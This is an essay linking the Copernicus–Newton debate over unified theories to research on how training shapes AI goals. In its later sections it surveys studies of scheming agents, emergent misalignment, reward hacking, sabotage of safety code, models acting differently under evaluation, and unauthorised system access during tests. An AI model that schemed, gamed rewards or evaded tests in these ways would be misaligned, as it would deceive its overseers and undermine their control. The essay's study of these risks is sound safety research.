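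Another worry is that we prefer unified theories as a matter of taste. Kuhn thought the first astronomers to choose between Copernicus and Ptolemy had only taste to guide them. Myrvold calls this premature, and his calculation partly supports him, since the factor of 100 for the year came from the improbability of a coincidence, not from a fondness for tidy systems. But the starting probabilities still depend on judgement. Myrvold allows that an astronomer with strong physical reasons against a moving Earth could see the force of the coincidence and still reject Copernicus. Ptolemy had such reasons, but the principle of inertia had removed them by 1687.

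Philosophers still disagree about whether Myrvold's measure is complete, and Castellani and her co-authors think it leaves out surprise. They argue that often no single theory could cover two very different sets of facts, so discovering that one can is evidence that the truth is unified. In their example, a new theory starts with about a 10 per cent chance of being right. Finding that it unifies the facts raises that chance to 18 per cent if a unified theory was bound to exist anyway, and to 66 per cent if there was only a 1 in 10 chance of one existing by accident.

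They use Newton as an illustration and claim that Kepler's rules do as well as gravitation on Myrvold's measure. That is doubtful, because Kepler's rules don't cover falling stones, while gravitation links a stone's fall to the Moon's orbit. But their point about surprise is sound, and it helps explain why some unified theories deserve so little credit.

The objection from unknown rivals is harder to answer. Nobody in 1700 could have listed Einstein's theory as an alternative, and a calculation of probabilities covers only the rivals that someone has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of such alternatives. For the present question, however, a rival matters only if it allows a stationary Earth. Clairaut's law with an added term did not, and in Einstein's theory the Sun's mass still dominates the planetary system. Unknown rivals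 were therefore a serious threat to the exact inverse-square law but a smaller one to the claim that the Earth moves.

### What the vortices lacked

Descartes' vortex theory shows that a theory can unify many subjects and still be wrong. As Smeenk and Schliesser note, the *Principles of Philosophy* offered one mechanical account of the planets, comets, magnetism and even earthquakes. Newton's Book 3 covered fewer subjects, so breadth alone could not have justified preferring his theory to Descartes'.

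Newton's theory had fewer subjects but tighter links between them. With gravitation, an astronomer could take a measurement from one place and calculate a number for another:

| Starting from | Calculated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The orbit of Venus | A year of 364.6 days | 365.3 days |
| The fall of a stone, and the Moon's distance | A month of 27.2 days | 27.3 days |
| Ganymede's period, and the distances of both moons | 16.7 days for Callisto | 16.7 days |

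The vortex theory gave no figure for any of these. If the Moon, at its present distance, had taken 20 days to go round the Earth instead of 27.3, a Cartesian would have made the Earth's vortex turn faster and left the rest of his system alone. Under gravitation, the Earth would have had to pull almost twice as hard, and a stone in Paris would have fallen 28 feet in the first second instead of 15, which anyone with a pendulum could have shown to be false.

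In Myrvold's terms, Descartes gave many facts a common origin without making them informative about one another, and only the second kind of unification adds to the evidence. The argument from surprise leads to the same conclusion. Castellani and colleagues observe that conspiracy theorists' methods are flexible enough to connect almost anything, so they were always going to find some unified story. Descartes's fluid was nearly as flexible, since its speed and density could be whatever the facts required, so it was no surprise that it could accommodate the planets, the tides and the magnet.

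The vortex theory nevertheless led many people to the correct conclusion that the Earth moves. In 1700, Cartesians and Newtonians each had a unified theory with the Sun in the middle, and neither group had a measurement of stellar parallax. Only the Newtonians could calculate the length of the year from the orbit of Venus.

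## 2025–2026: What a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals would need

AI developers face a problem like the tie between Copernicus and Tycho. They can watch what an AI system does, but several incompatible accounts of its goals fit the same good behaviour.

Large language models are networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first pre-train a network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. They then train it to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the network's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers don't write goals into the numbers directly, and there is no accepted method for working out a network's goals from them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly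 powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers want, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests.

### Four accounts of one coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use the example of an agent that learns to write code. Its reward in training is the number of test cases its code passes, plus a score from a second model that judges the result. Suppose that after training the agent writes good code and scores well. At least four aims would explain this:

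- It aims at what its developers intended.
- It aims at reward.
- It has some long-term goal of its own, such as making paperclips, and earns reward so that developers will put it to use with that goal intact. Researchers call such a system a schemer.
- It has a patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the judge in another, which together earn a high reward.

Developers can tell some of these aims apart with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

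| Aim | Ordinary coding task | Honest test | A real chance to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | Writes good code | Declines | Declines |
| Reward | Writes good code | Accepts | Depends on where the reward lies |
| A long-term goal of its own | Writes good code | Probably declines, to stay in use | Probably takes it |
| A patchwork of drives | Writes good code | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |

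The honest test exposes the agent that aims at reward, but it does not distinguish a careful schemer from an agent with the intended aim. The observation in the last column would distinguish them, so the underdetermination is transient. But developers need to know which agent they have before anyone makes that observation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use.

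### What Newton's theory supplied

Newton broke the earlier tie with a theory of forces. It supplied six things that a theory of AI goals would also need:

- premises that the rival sides share, as Tychonists shared the periods of Jupiter's moons
- a quantity that unrelated phenomena measure in agreement, as several orbits measured the mass of the Sun
- correct predictions in cases that nobody used to build the theory, such as the delay of Halley's comet
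- deviations that lead to a discovery, as the errors of Uranus led to Neptune
- a predicted size for an effect that nobody has yet seen, as the brightness of the stars gave a rough size for their parallax
- a clear statement of what stays undetermined, such as Newton's unpublished proposition about a force that keeps the Earth at rest

This list comes from the history of gravitation. AI researchers have not adopted it as a standard, and the theories of AI goals discussed below are much younger than Newton's was when it passed its hardest tests. Some researchers compare neural networks with Kepler and Newton, but they are asking whether a network has learned a law of nature, not what goals it has.

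### A network that predicted orbits without the force law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. To test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a small amount of data about forces and looked at how it extrapolated, because a model's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from limited data. A network that had learned gravitation should have produced an inverse-square force.

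The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to recover the network's force law. The result was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another, whereas Newton's law had given matching answers in different cases.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. The paper contrasts Kepler's geometric fits, which predict what happens next, with Newton's laws, which explain why. When the researchers changed the training so that predictions varied smoothly and small errors did not build up, the network learned to fit ellipses. It represented forces only when they also limited its input to the planet's most recent positions.

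So accurate prediction did not show which rule the network had learned, and changing the design changed the rule. If the same holds for goals, a long record of good answers is weak evidence that a model has the goal its developers wanted. It may not hold, because a goal may be easier or harder to learn than a force law.

### Selection by behaviour

The behavioural selection model, like the rival accounts, assumes that reinforcement learning strengthens any pattern in the network that leads to rewarded actions, whatever the pattern aims at. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram from the agent's actions, through reward, to the agent's influence once it is in use. They then ask how far pursuing each possible aim would cause that aim to be selected.

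An agent that aims at reward does well in training, because training selects for reward. An agent with a long-term goal also does well, because being selected helps it achieve that goal. An agent with the intended aim does slightly worse whenever the scoring is flawed. If a test case is wrong, for example, an agent that aims at reward will write wrong code to pass it, while an agent with the intended aim will lose the point.

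This is a clear framework, and a supporter of any of the four accounts could use it. But if three aims would all have earned the maximum reward, the rewards cannot change the odds between them, just as better planetary positions could not change the odds between Copernicus and Tycho. The answer then depends on which aims were more likely before selection, and here Mallen and Shlegeris can only list considerations that pull in different directions:

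- Simplicity may favour one general aim over a patchwork, because the network needs fewer numbers to represent it.
- Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, because a great many long-term goals would all lead to scheming.
- Speed favours a patchwork, because narrow rules need less reasoning.

These arguments are inconclusive without numbers. Suppose that any particular long-term goal takes ten more yes-or-no choices to specify than "get reward" does, and that each extra choice halves the probability. Each such goal is then 1/1,024 as likely as reward-seeking. If there are 1,024 such goals, schemers are as likely as reward-seekers, and if there are 100, schemers are about a tenth as likely. Nobody knows the number of choices or the number of goals, so these arguments are no more decisive than the arguments from harmony were for Hooke.

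Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, does put numbers on a preference for simpler solutions. For *n* training examples, the weight that an ideal Bayesian learner gives to a solution is roughly

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where *L* is the solution's average error per example and λ measures its complexity, or how finely the network's numbers must be tuned to produce it. Suppose a crude solution has an error 0.001 higher than an accurate one, but a λ that is lower by 10. The two carry equal weight when 0.001*n* = 10 ln *n*, at about 117,000 examples. With fewer examples the learner prefers the crude solution, and with more it switches.

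A theory that predicts when a network should change its solution has the merit that experiments can show it to be wrong. Researchers have estimated λ, the complexity term, in small language models and seen it change as new internal structures formed. But real training is not ideal Bayesian learning, and the formula has no term for goals, so two solutions could have the same error and complexity but give the network different goals.

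### Personas and insecure code

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from pre-training instead. To predict text written by and about many people, a network has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas. On their account, later training picks out and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. Training on an example should then make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

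The main evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying it wished to harm or rule over humans, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, although the code was the same.

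In 2025 a group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar effect with reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. In another version, the group told the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

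Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the example implies about the character. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably careless or malicious, but someone who does it on request is only following instructions. They compare this with a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for the same behaviour in a school play. The idea also covers a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

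The persona model connects facts that had looked unrelated, but the experiments on insecure code and cheating came before the 2026 paper, so their fit with the model is modest evidence for it. The model also predicts only the direction of an effect, so it can't be used to derive the 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o or explain why another model should score higher or lower. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing it by adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pre-training documents. The finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly, as the persona model predicts.

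The behavioural selection model can also explain the cheating experiment. If the instructions permit cheating, an agent that aims to follow instructions can earn as much reward as one that aims at reward, so training is less likely to replace it. Because both theories can explain the experiment, it cannot decide between them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly complains that most work on personas does not look for evidence that could distinguish rival accounts of motivation.

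The two theories seem to disagree about the future. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of human text to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona explains behaviour even now. Researchers could test this by holding pre-training fixed, increasing the reinforcement learning step by step, and measuring how well a description of the Assistant's character still predicts what the model does.

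### One quantity or several

This field's nearest equivalent to a measured mass comes from activations, the patterns of activity inside a network as it processes text. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in GPT-4o that grew stronger in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose when they artificially strengthened the pattern and fell when they weakened it. The same pattern was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy that shifted in the same way whether a prompt or further training had produced the trait. In both studies, one internal quantity links separately observable phenomena.

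Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, went a step further towards prediction. They used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before any narrow training, to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This is still a correlation fitted to data, whereas Newton used a pendulum to calculate the Moon's fall without fitting anything.

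Another experiment suggests that good and bad behaviour may not depend on a single quantity. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then steered it towards honesty by adding to its activations a fixed pattern taken from the original model. The last column gives the results for two ways of steering.

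| | Original model | After risky training | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, per cent | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 and 20.8 |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Honesty score, per cent | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 and 74.6 |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but reversed at most half of the rise in misaligned answers and less than a third of the fall in the alignment score. If one underlying quantity determined all three numbers, we would expect them to recover together. Honesty's larger recovery is unsurprising because the researchers steered specifically towards it, and nobody knows how the three scales relate. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that a model has a single, measurable degree of goodness.

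Marks and colleagues caution that patterns a network keeps from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns it forms later. All such findings could therefore favour personas simply because they are what current methods can detect.

### Mistakes that could be informative

Language models sometimes behave in ways no human character would. They have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Certain strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses.

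Marks and colleagues think these cases are compatible with their theory. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the real boiling point. Either way, the author is trying to write the character. Marks and colleagues suggest that a network is likewise portraying the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well.

This explanation may be right, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they look for a second effect of the same cause, as astronomers did. They could have the network write as several other knowledgeable characters. If the network can't compare 9.11 with 9.9, all of the characters should make the mistake. If only the Assistant makes it, the cause is in the Assistant's character or outside the theory.

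METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, asked for similar work in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. Testers had seen the model misbehave in minor ways, including cheating. METR considered this weak evidence of some misaligned goals, but not a strong sign of a dangerous one. Without an investigation of why the failures happened, METR remained somewhat unsure that Anthropic's assessment was comprehensive.

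### Finding nothing, and knowing what there was to find

In the same March 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before this counted as a sign of dangerous goals. Tycho could say that his instruments would show a shift of about one minute of arc. Without a comparable figure, nobody can tell whether a clean result means the model has no dangerous goal or the test was too weak to find one.

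Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument, and one of its main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments on training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

In October, METR reviewed this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would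 have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

The arithmetic of the missing parallax shows why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten models trained in a certain way has a dangerous goal, and that the assessment never flags a model without one.

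| Chance that the assessment would detect a dangerous goal | Probability of a dangerous goal after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 8.2 per cent |

None of the three assessments finds a dangerous goal. The first result nearly rules one out, while the last hardly changes the estimated probability of one. A theory of how training shapes goals could predict how a model with a given goal would behave in each test, so that researchers could calculate the chance of detecting it.

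Researchers can also measure that chance directly by checking whether a search finds cases they already know about. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with a first stage that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

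That is better than a clean result alone, but four successes are weak evidence. A search that detects only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like. A hidden goal is harder to search for than a break-in, because nobody has a confirmed example from ordinary training to practise on.

### What would stay undetermined

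Both theories have limits that their authors acknowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris leave open what a reward-seeking agent would do once there is no more reward to earn, and say their model will not help much if chance events early in training largely decide which motives form later. The follow-up post lists reflection as the most important omission, since an AI that thinks about its own aims might revise them. Marks and colleagues do not know whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in a model, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own and only be playing the Assistant.

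Some of this uncertainty may be harmless. An aim that would never change what a model does, in any situation, would be like the extra force in Newton's unpublished proposition, and developers could safely ignore it. But if an aim shows itself only when the model has a real chance to seize power, developers could find out by observation whether the model has it, but the test would be unacceptably dangerous. Methods that look inside the network might avoid that danger, and Mallen and Shlegeris think a model would find it harder to disguise its low-level computations than its behaviour. They also warn that such methods may be too unreliable to depend on heavily.

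### Where the comparison with planets fails

A language model, unlike Jupiter, might behave differently because someone is watching. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing it as adding a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. METR expects that models can recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. Better instruments brought a star's parallax steadily closer to detection, but more testing may not make a hidden goal easier to detect, particularly if developers then train against the tests.

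The word "goal" may also cover several things in one model. A model could have one aim when it writes code and another when it chats, whereas a body has only one mass. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic's research that was motivated to reward hack only in coding. They define a motivation so broadly that some collection of motivations can describe any behaviour. They regard this as useful because it lets them treat simple habits and long-term plans in one framework. But it also makes their vocabulary flexible, somewhat like Descartes' fluid, so the theory has content only where it predicts which motivations training will favour.

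Newton could assume that the law he found for Jupiter would also hold for Saturn and would not change over time. AI developers keep changing their methods and making their models larger. METR thought the changes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be significant enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic lists sudden changes as models get larger among the limitations of its August report.

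AI researchers have a large advantage over astronomers because they can train the same network again with one thing changed. Astronomers could not double the Sun's mass to see what the planets would do. Betley and colleagues learned more from changing the user's request in the training examples than they could have from talking to the finished model. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the route taken in training matters by repeating one narrow training run with different learning schedules. They wanted to see whether the network would settle on a better-behaved solution that fitted the training data equally well, and found no strong example of one.
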